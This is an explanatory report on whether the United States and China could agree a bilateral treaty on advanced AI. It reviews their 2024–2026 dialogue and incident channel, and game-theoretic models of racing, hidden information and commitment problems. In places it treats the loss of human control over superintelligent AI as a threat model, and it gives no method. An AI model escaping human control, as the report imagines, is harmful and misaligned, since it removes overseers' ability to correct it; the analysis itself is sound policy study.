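# Bilateral treaties on advanced AI between rival powers: commitment, private information and inspection by AI

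## What a treaty on advanced AI would cover, and where the United States and China stand

A bilateral treaty on advanced AI would govern how two rival states build, test, release or use their most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, the pair that most proposals concern, have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders have also endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, over major military operations. Neither government has accepted a limit on the AI it may develop.

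A treaty, in the legal sense, is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Most of what leaders announce after a summit is only a political commitment, which a government can drop without breaking the law. This difference matters less between two great powers, since no court can force either to comply. But negotiators who draft a treaty have to settle matters that a summit statement can skip, such as what the terms mean and how a party may leave. They also have to agree on verification, which means how each side will collect and judge evidence that the other is keeping the rules.

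### What there is to regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by passing enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple arithmetical units and adjusting billions or trillions of numbers inside the network to improve its outputs. These numbers are the model weights. Running the trained model means using the weights to answer a question or carry out a task, which doesn't change them in ordinary use.

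Training and running AI models both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Companies house these chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy electricity and cooling supplies. Analysts measure compute in chips or in arithmetical operations, and can convert between the two. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is equivalent to 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

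An operation of that size is hard to hide completely, but the model it produces can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, though the thief still needs chips to run the model. This difference explains much of the proposals' design, because outsiders can count chips and buildings, while the owner of the weights has strong reasons to keep outsiders away from them.

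Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap on operations would permit more capable models over time.

### Four kinds of agreement

The least demanding measure is an incident hotline. Each state promises to tell the other quickly when something has gone wrong, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the planned AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". A hotline restricts nothing, and a state can defeat it by staying silent, since the other may never learn that there was anything to report.

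An exchange of testing methods goes a little further. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons, for example, and whether it stays within the limits they set for it. Two governments could compare how they run such tests. Each would then have a better chance of catching a dangerous model in its own country, and neither would need to trust the other very much, because a test's usefulness doesn't depend on who supplied it. However, a detailed test for a dangerous ability can show a rival what the tester knows about producing that ability.

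Limits on particular uses are promises not to do certain things with AI, whatever models a state has. The standard example is a promise that no machine will decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Such a promise can require little sacrifice, because neither government is likely to want a machine to make that decision. It is also very hard to check, because the evidence is inside closely guarded military command systems, and an operator can change software in minutes without any sign that a satellite could detect.

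The fourth kind of treaty, a pacing agreement, would slow or cap the development of more capable AI. It might limit the compute in a single training run, the number of chips in a country, or the interval between one generation of models and the next. It might also forbid models with certain abilities until tests show that developers can control them. Only this kind of treaty directly changes how fast the two states advance, so it can affect which of them is ahead and for how long. The leading state has to consider whether it would lose its lead, and the lagging state, which is behind but could still catch up, whether it would be agreeing to stay behind. Both have to consider whether the other would continue development in secret. Most of the hard problems about a treaty arise with pacing agreements, and the United States and China have so far not come close to making one.

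A government could agree to these in order, starting with the hotline to build some confidence. But the early steps may not lead to the later ones. For example, exchanging testing methods produces almost no evidence about what the other side is training, and a pacing agreement would depend on that evidence.

### Why two states, and how far apart they are

American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the world's frontier models, so a treaty between the two countries would cover most frontier development. Each country is also the other's reason for not slowing down. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

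A treaty between only the United States and China would not cover all the places where advanced chips are made and used. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips and depend on Dutch machines. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in mid-November 2026, with new steps that cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A treaty that counted only the chips on American and Chinese soil would miss the chips in those data centres.

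The United States leads China in advanced AI by most measures, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best published Chinese models had trailed the best published American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate relies on test scores, which developers can raise by tuning models for well-known tests. It also excludes models that companies and governments have not released, so a state that keeps its best model secret looks further behind, or less far ahead, than it is. And a three-year average is a poor guide to the gap in any given month, especially when the gap is only months long.

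The gap in compute is much wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, as of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. However, the dataset covered only some 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and secret facilities are what it would be most likely to miss. The shares also refer to where the machines are located, and their users may be elsewhere. Companies have been building so quickly since then that these shares are out of date.

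The most recent statement about chips comes from Bessent, an interested party, who on 20 November 2026 described Chinese chipmakers as "probably many years behind" but offered no measurement. AsiaOne reported that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could purchase under licence, and that they had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own. The low number of orders is weak evidence either way, since a country may turn down foreign chips because its own are good enough or because it accepts worse ones for the sake of independence.

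These estimates are compatible. If its engineers are efficient and others' methods spread quickly, a country with far fewer and weaker chips can keep its best published models within months of the frontier and still be unable to run as many copies of them. A negotiator would care about both model quality and the number of copies, but would most like to know how good each side's best unreleased system is, which none of these figures covers.

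### The official record, from November 2024 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government-level meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a commitment both governments included in their published accounts of the meeting. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach the people who decide. It included no procedure for checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later.

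Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years. The American fact sheet on the results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new bodies to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. China's Fudan University (2026) said the visit helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Since there is no agreed text on AI, that is best read as a judgement about the diplomatic atmosphere.

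In September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington, the United States and China held what a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson described as their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, so "first" must mean first within that mechanism. Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the September talks. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

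Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, and the two passages on AI are close but not identical. The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), records agreement on three things:

- a China–US AI Dialogue, in which the two sides exchange views on risks and benefits;
- a next exchange "in November 2026";
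- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The American passage has the same three items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages side by side, and the American one puts the next exchange "by" November, which would allow an earlier date. The passages also differ in what they call the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. This difference has no practical effect yet, but if the two governments can publish different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology, agreeing on the definitions in a treaty will take some work.

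The two passages are only a few sentences long. They do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or give a date for opening the channel. They set no limit on developing or using AI and provide no way for either side to check anything. They also lack the marks of a binding agreement, such as signatures, a date of entry into force or a withdrawal clause. Outside the numbered list, the Chinese text also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not specific to AI, but it could matter in an emergency involving AI. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister adds that the leaders agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", without specifying how.

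Some of the gaps were on the agenda for November, at least on the Chinese side. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations had told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in the next round. The account set out three directions. The first was a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if a state fails to report. These rules would make using the hotline closer to an obligation than a courtesy. The third was a wider conversation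 that gives more countries a voice. US Treasury Secretary Bessent set out more modest expectations in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced the most substantial item so far. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he put it differently: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

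The two versions differ in scope. The first covers every military decision that involves AI, including those of a missile-defence system that has seconds to react, while the second covers only the launch of major operations and would not restrict most automated weapons. "Involved" is also vague, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is, in a sense, involved. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention the pledge or military decisions. For now, the evidence for the pledge is one American official's description of a conversation. That description may well be accurate, and it is consistent with the Lima statement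 of 2024, but neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out.

It is unconfirmed whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, counted their talks around Shenzhen as the session, or postponed it. Neither government has announced a cancellation.

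### Who wants a slowdown

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly proposed to the other that they slow AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi has also asked for communication and coordination on safety. He comes closer in tone to proposing a slowdown, but a government can call for human control and still develop AI as fast as possible. After the September summit, Trump was unwilling to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

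Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has given the firmest refusal. He accepts dialogue with China but wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. He would probably object to Chinese inspectors too, as a form of outside control over American AI, even though two states could police each other under a bilateral treaty without any global governance.

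The pressure for restraint comes mainly from outside the two governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it. ChinaTechNews.com said the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from well-known people in technology and politics. Much of the public argument confuses stricter regulation at home with a negotiated slowdown. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposed that the dialogue take up an intermediate subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to 玉渊谭天 that California could move first and build some trust while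 Washington moved slowly, though a state government cannot commit the country to a treaty.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne listed two pieces of unfinished business for that meeting, both about trade: the final tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of the tariff truce. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

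## How hidden information can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer

A pacing agreement might suit both Washington and Beijing even though neither has publicly proposed one. Two governments can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to racing, because each knows things about itself that the other cannot see and has reasons to mislead the other about them. Political scientists developed this explanation to account for war, and much of their reasoning also applies to an AI race.

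### Why a costly race leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war is costly. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both would have done better to agree on it at the start and skip the fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to cover what stopped them from finding that settlement, as well as what each side hoped to gain by fighting.

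In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose the prize, the military and economic advantages of reaching much more capable AI first, is worth 1. The leading state wins a race with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by racing. That loss includes money, shortcuts on safety, and the chance that the rivalry turns into sabotage or war. Racing is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the leading state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the lagging state. Any agreement that splits the prize so that the leading state gets between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than racing. At 0.7, for instance, each side is better off by the 0.1 it would have lost by racing.

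Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It runs from the leading state's chance of winning minus its own cost to that chance plus the lagging state's cost, so its width is the sum of the two costs. The deal need not be fair in any other sense. The leading state gets more because it would probably win.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. Third, the prize can be divided. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rarely the real obstacle, since states can add payments or link one dispute to another.

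The assumption that the stakes can be divided is harder to defend for AI. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that it makes little sense to treat technology races as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner may gain a sudden and enormous jump in power. This is right about the technology itself, since two states cannot both be first, but negotiators would be bargaining over things that can be divided, such as chips, the timing of new models and trade concessions. A sudden jump in power instead creates a commitment problem, because the winner could later take back whatever it had conceded. This problem would arise even if neither state had any secrets.

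### When the leading state cannot see its rival's strength

Now suppose that the lagging state is either weak or strong, and only the lagging state knows which. Racing still costs each side 0.1.

| If the lagging state is | Leading state's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leading state | Value of racing to the lagging state | Largest share the leading state can get by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
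| weak | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| strong | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Let the leading state make one demand, which the lagging state can accept or refuse. If it demands 0.6, the lagging state accepts whether it is weak or strong. If it demands 0.9, a weak state accepts, but a strong one refuses and races, and the leading state ends up with 0.4. (Nothing in between is worth asking for, because a strong state would refuse it and a weak one would have accepted 0.9.)

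If the leading state believes its rival is weak with probability w, the demand for 0.9 has an expected value of 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w), or 0.4 + 0.5w. This is more than the safe 0.6 whenever w is above 0.4. So the leading state can do better by gambling even when it thinks its rival is probably not weak.

If w = 2/3, the leading state's average chance of winning is 0.7, as in the earlier example without secrets. It demands 0.9, which is worth about 0.73 to it on average. One time in three the rival is strong and the two states race, although both would have preferred any split giving the leading state between 0.4 and 0.6. The leading state made the best demand it could given what it knew, and the strong rival was right to refuse it.

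Fearon proved more generally that when the side making the demand cannot learn the other's costs of fighting, and its own costs are small enough, its best demand carries some risk of conflict. The condition on its own costs matters for AI because a leading state that seriously feared an accident would see racing as more costly, so it would ask for less and race less often. If racing cost the leading state 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would gamble only when w was above 0.625.

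A single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a simplification, but longer talks don't remove the problem. Real negotiators go back and forth and can learn something from a refusal, though a weak state can also refuse a first offer to look strong.

Both sides can also lack information at the same time. If the leading state thinks it would win with probability 0.8, and the lagging state thinks its own chance is 0.6, they value racing at 0.7 and 0.5 of the prize. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and so refused real concessions, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their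 own army had improved.

Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so in Fearon's strict theory such disagreements must come from secrets. He acknowledged that real leaders may not behave this way. If they did, a government that met unexpected firmness in a crisis would conclude that it was less likely to win a war, and he knew of no clear instance of that. Leaders may simply interpret the same complicated evidence differently. With AI, this could matter as much as secrecy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that researchers remain divided on how soon superintelligence might arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it. It defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Two governments could share all their information and still disagree on both questions.

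### What states hide about AI

An outsider who counts chips and buildings still doesn't know what the chips are running, how good the results are, or what the government intends to do with them. The table lists five kinds of private information and the direction in which a state might distort each one.

| Private information | A state may gain by overstating it when | A state may gain by understating it when |
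|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best unreleased model | it wants better terms, or hopes the rival will give up | the rival is close and would speed up in response |
| Secret projects | it wants the rival to think a race is hopeless | an agreement would cap them, or the rival might sabotage them |
| Algorithms that get more out of each chip | it has few chips and wants to look able to catch up | the rival could copy them, or would tighten controls on chips |
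| Fear of accidents | it wants the rival to slow down as well | it doesn't want to look desperate for a deal |
| Resolve, meaning willingness to bear the costs of racing | it is bargaining over terms | it doesn't want to look like the aggressor |

Fear of accidents is probably the most awkward of these. In the first example, racing was worth 0.2 to the lagging state. If its leaders are frightened enough to put their cost of racing at 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing is worth only 0.1 to them. If the leading state learns this, it can demand up to 0.9 instead of 0.8. A frightened government therefore has a reason to hide its fear. If both governments do this, each may conclude that the other is indifferent to the danger, and neither will propose the slowdown that both privately want.

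Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two cases from the nuclear age in which states distorted the truth in opposite directions. In the first, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviets had 4. Khrushchev acknowledged that he had been bluffing, and his bluff had helped to speed up the American missile buildup.

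This false belief can't explain all of the American build-up, though Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the build-up as a product of it. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that the belief was false.

South Africa, by contrast, put secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious and embargoed nuclear fuel, but foreign governments did not realise how advanced the programme was, and no rival raced to match it.

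A state that lags in AI might exaggerate its progress to win better terms, or hide it so that the leading state does not tighten its chip controls. An outside observer who sees only the state's public claims can't tell whether they overstate or understate its progress, or by how much.

### Why plain statements settle little

Rival states cannot solve this problem just by telling each other how strong they are, because a weak state gains by claiming to be strong. In the example with weak and strong rivals, a lagging state gets 0.4 if the leading state believes it is strong, but only 0.1 if the leading state knows it is weak. Weak and strong states will therefore both say they are strong, and the leading state learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved that when announcements have no direct effect on either side's payoff, the side making the demand makes the same demand whatever the other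 side says, as long as it does not choose its demand at random.

He found the pattern in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had no intention of fighting, and German leaders largely disregarded it.

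Much of what officials now say about AI has the same weakness. Bessent may well have been right about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are, but he would have had reason to say it even if he were wrong, because it suggests that American chip controls are working.

A signal of strength is informative only if a state without that strength would not find it worthwhile to send. Fearon's list of common signals includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down.

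Suppose that the two sides split the savings from not racing equally once the leading state knows how strong the lagging state is, and that the leading state treats any state without proof of strength as weak. A strong lagging state then gets 0.5 with proof and 0.4 if it refuses a poor offer and races, so it will give up at most 0.1 to prove its strength. A weak state gets 0.2 if the leading state recognises its weakness and 0.5 if its bluff works, so it will give up as much as 0.3 to fake the proof. A useful signal must therefore lower a strong state's payoff by less than 0.1 and a weak state's by more than 0.3.

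Announcing an expensive data centre would probably fail that test, because a state with poor algorithms can build one as easily as a state with good algorithms. Demonstrating a very capable model would pass, because the demonstration is easy for a state that has the model and impossible for one that does not. But the rival also learns from a demonstration what is achievable, and if the model is released publicly, the rival can study it. The Japanese were in a similar position in 1904. They could not have convinced the Russians without explaining how they planned to win, which would have made them less likely to win.

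Other signals show resolve because they are dangerous. A state that mobilises its army, for example, accepts a real risk of war. A crash programme in AI, visible from orbit, would also show resolve, but it would do so by starting the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### When a warning speeds up the rival

Voluntary disclosure can also change how hard the other side works. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews earlier economic work on research races, which suggested that firms reveal progress to show strength and commitment, or to push cautious competitors into quitting. That should work when the leader is out of reach, but a follower that could still catch up may respond by working faster.

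*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this second situation, in which the disclosure is a warning about danger. Its opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped people fix the software, but it also informed competitors that a model with this ability existed. The chief executive of OpenAI, a rival company, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

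In the model, a laboratory that has proof of a danger either warns publicly or stays silent. Its rival knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it takes a warning as a sign that it may be falling behind. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of the warnings. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings but also more racing. If the reward is large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

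The most effective remedy in the illustration is to add a channel, hidden from the rival, to the people who can fix the problem. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. These figures depend on inputs that Ding chose, so they are useful mainly for showing the direction of the effects.

The model concerns companies, but governments probably face a similar incentive, which raises a doubt about the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. Warnings would go directly to the rival, so the confidential remedy is not available. If an American laboratory had an accident with a model far more advanced than any China was known to have, the US government would have to weigh the benefit of warning Beijing against what the warning would reveal. It might reasonably choose to report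 only minor incidents.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Even if two states hid nothing from each other, whether they would keep to a slower pace would depend on what they think they would gain by winning the race and what they think could go wrong. Most of the disagreement among formal models of the AI race comes from different assumptions about those two beliefs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when an AI race has this form. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, exactly one of two countries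 gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI.

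A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, but it also suffers the shared loss c. If the gain exceeds c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes. Both countries can hold back, which is better for both, or both can accelerate, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose A − B is 1 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 0.3 and a coordination problem if c is above 0.3.

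The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a race its rival has already started. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing. If a second racer added danger worth more than 0.3, a country might sensibly hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

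They also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way. Under their payoffs, a country that believes its rival will hold back with probability q should hold back too only if q is greater than the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. With a gain of 0.3 and a shared cost of 0.5, it needs to be more than 60 per cent confident. If the shared cost is 0.4, the figure rises to 75 per cent. So even a country that prefers mutual restraint will race if it has too much doubt that its rival will hold back.

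Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. People who favour racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. They also argue that losing control of a system able to defeat any military would be a catastrophe for whoever built it, and that the few people who did control it could overturn their own country's political system. A decisive advantage would also require very rapid progress, they add, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system.

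Katzke and Futerman's best point is the last one, that a larger prize brings a larger danger. Abraham and colleagues let the two vary independently. But Katzke and Futerman don't show that the danger is large enough to make the race a trust dilemma. That would require the expected cost to outweigh the gain from accelerating alone, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their concern about political systems also applies most to democracies, because a government that already concentrates power may not count further concentration as a cost.

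In one example of how fragile restraint could be, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which would be just as bad for the United States as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it goes ahead, even though it is 80 per cent sure that China would not.

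Private information about how each state sees the prize and the danger makes a trust dilemma hard for two states to resolve. Fearon wrote that if both states prefer mutual restraint and only need to coordinate, communication should easily solve the problem. That is right when each state knows what the other prefers. But a government that intends to race also gains if its rival slows down, so it would make the same promise of restraint as a sincere government.

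The results of other recent models also depend on the shared danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled a single round between the United States and China and found that each would sabotage the other, although cooperation would give the highest growth. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes made the outcome worse. Only adding shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

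*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything, so the danger of uncontrolled AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the rivals are competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that the others will give up first.

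Whether restraint is stable depends as much on the value of coming first as on the danger. If advances in AI spread gradually, the lagging state can stay close by adopting what others invent, and coming first is worth little more than coming second. Even a modest shared risk is then enough to make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues mention that the second mover may do better, since it can learn from the first mover's mistakes. Katzke and Futerman agree that there is no good case for a race to superintelligence if winning it would not bring a decisive advantage.

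Governments act on their beliefs about the prize and the danger, and those beliefs may be wrong. A government that expects a huge prize and thinks the warnings are exaggerated will act as if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger is real. The public record doesn't show which beliefs the American and Chinese leaders hold. President Trump's warnings about regulation fit a prisoner's dilemma, and President Xi's calls for human control fit a trust dilemma, but each would say the same for bargaining purposes whatever he believed.

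### Whether more information makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that reducing secrecy can backfire, even though secrets can prevent agreement. In their model, two states with different capabilities each decide how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it risks a disaster that harms both. The race is "decisive" when a small lead in performance makes victory almost certain.

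When states learn each other's capabilities, both can relax if they turn out to be far apart, but both cut corners on safety if they turn out to be close. In most versions of the race the relaxing effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information. In very decisive races between hostile states, the corner-cutting effect can be stronger, and openness then makes disaster more likely.

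The clearest case is the extreme one, in which the state with the better performance is certain to win and both states know each other's capabilities. The leading state's safety level, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, then equals its lead divided by the hostility between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. If hostility is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. A lead of only 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, so the winner has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

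The paper's historical example of a close race is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, partly because the United States had underestimated Soviet progress. He began to prioritise it after the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later.

It isn't clear which of these situations the United States and China are in. Their published models have been only months apart, which suggests a close race, but the gap in computing power is much wider. A wide gap doesn't guarantee calm either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind waits to use a dangerous technology until it catches up, if hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a wider gap raises the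 risk when hostility is high.

Fearon's argument favours openness, while the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a reason to be wary of it. They differ because states in Fearon's theory can use the information to agree on a split, whereas states in the model cannot make agreements and can only respond to news about a rival by racing harder or less hard. The timing of disclosure could therefore be important for a lagging state that has secretly almost caught up. If it reveals its progress outside negotiations, the leading state may respond by cutting corners. If it does so during negotiations on a pacing agreement, the leading state has a reason to offer better terms, though the lagging state would still have to prove its progress without handing over the secrets behind it.

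## Why promises between a leading and a lagging state are hard to believe

A commitment problem could keep the United States and China from signing a treaty even if each could see everything the other had, including unreleased models, secret projects and private fears of an accident. With that openness, they would agree about who was likely to win a race and could work out a settlement that both preferred to racing. But a treaty has to last for years, and in that time one of them may become much stronger. It can promise now not to exploit that strength, but its rival can see that it will later have both the power and a reason to break the promise.

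*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses Britain's path to war in 1939 to separate the commitment problem from hidden information. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, but as they learned more, they became surer that he wanted more than they would ever concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more would have made a settlement easier.

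Powell also argued that a dispute over a prize that can't be divided, such as coming first in an AI race, is really a commitment problem. The two states could draw lots for the prize, with odds that match each one's chance of winning the race. Each would have the same chance as before, and neither would have to spend resources on racing. But the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

### When the leading state pulls away

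In Powell's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. For an AI treaty, a period can stand for the time both governments need to notice a change and agree on new terms. Each state values the next period's benefit at δ times the present one. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Powell calls this total B. Either state can instead stop bargaining and secure what it can by force, which destroys some of the benefit.

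Suppose that power is shifting towards the leading state. Let C be what the lagging state can secure by confronting it now, and F what the leading state could secure by force one period later. In this simplified notation, Powell's condition for conflict is:

C > 1 + δ(B − F)

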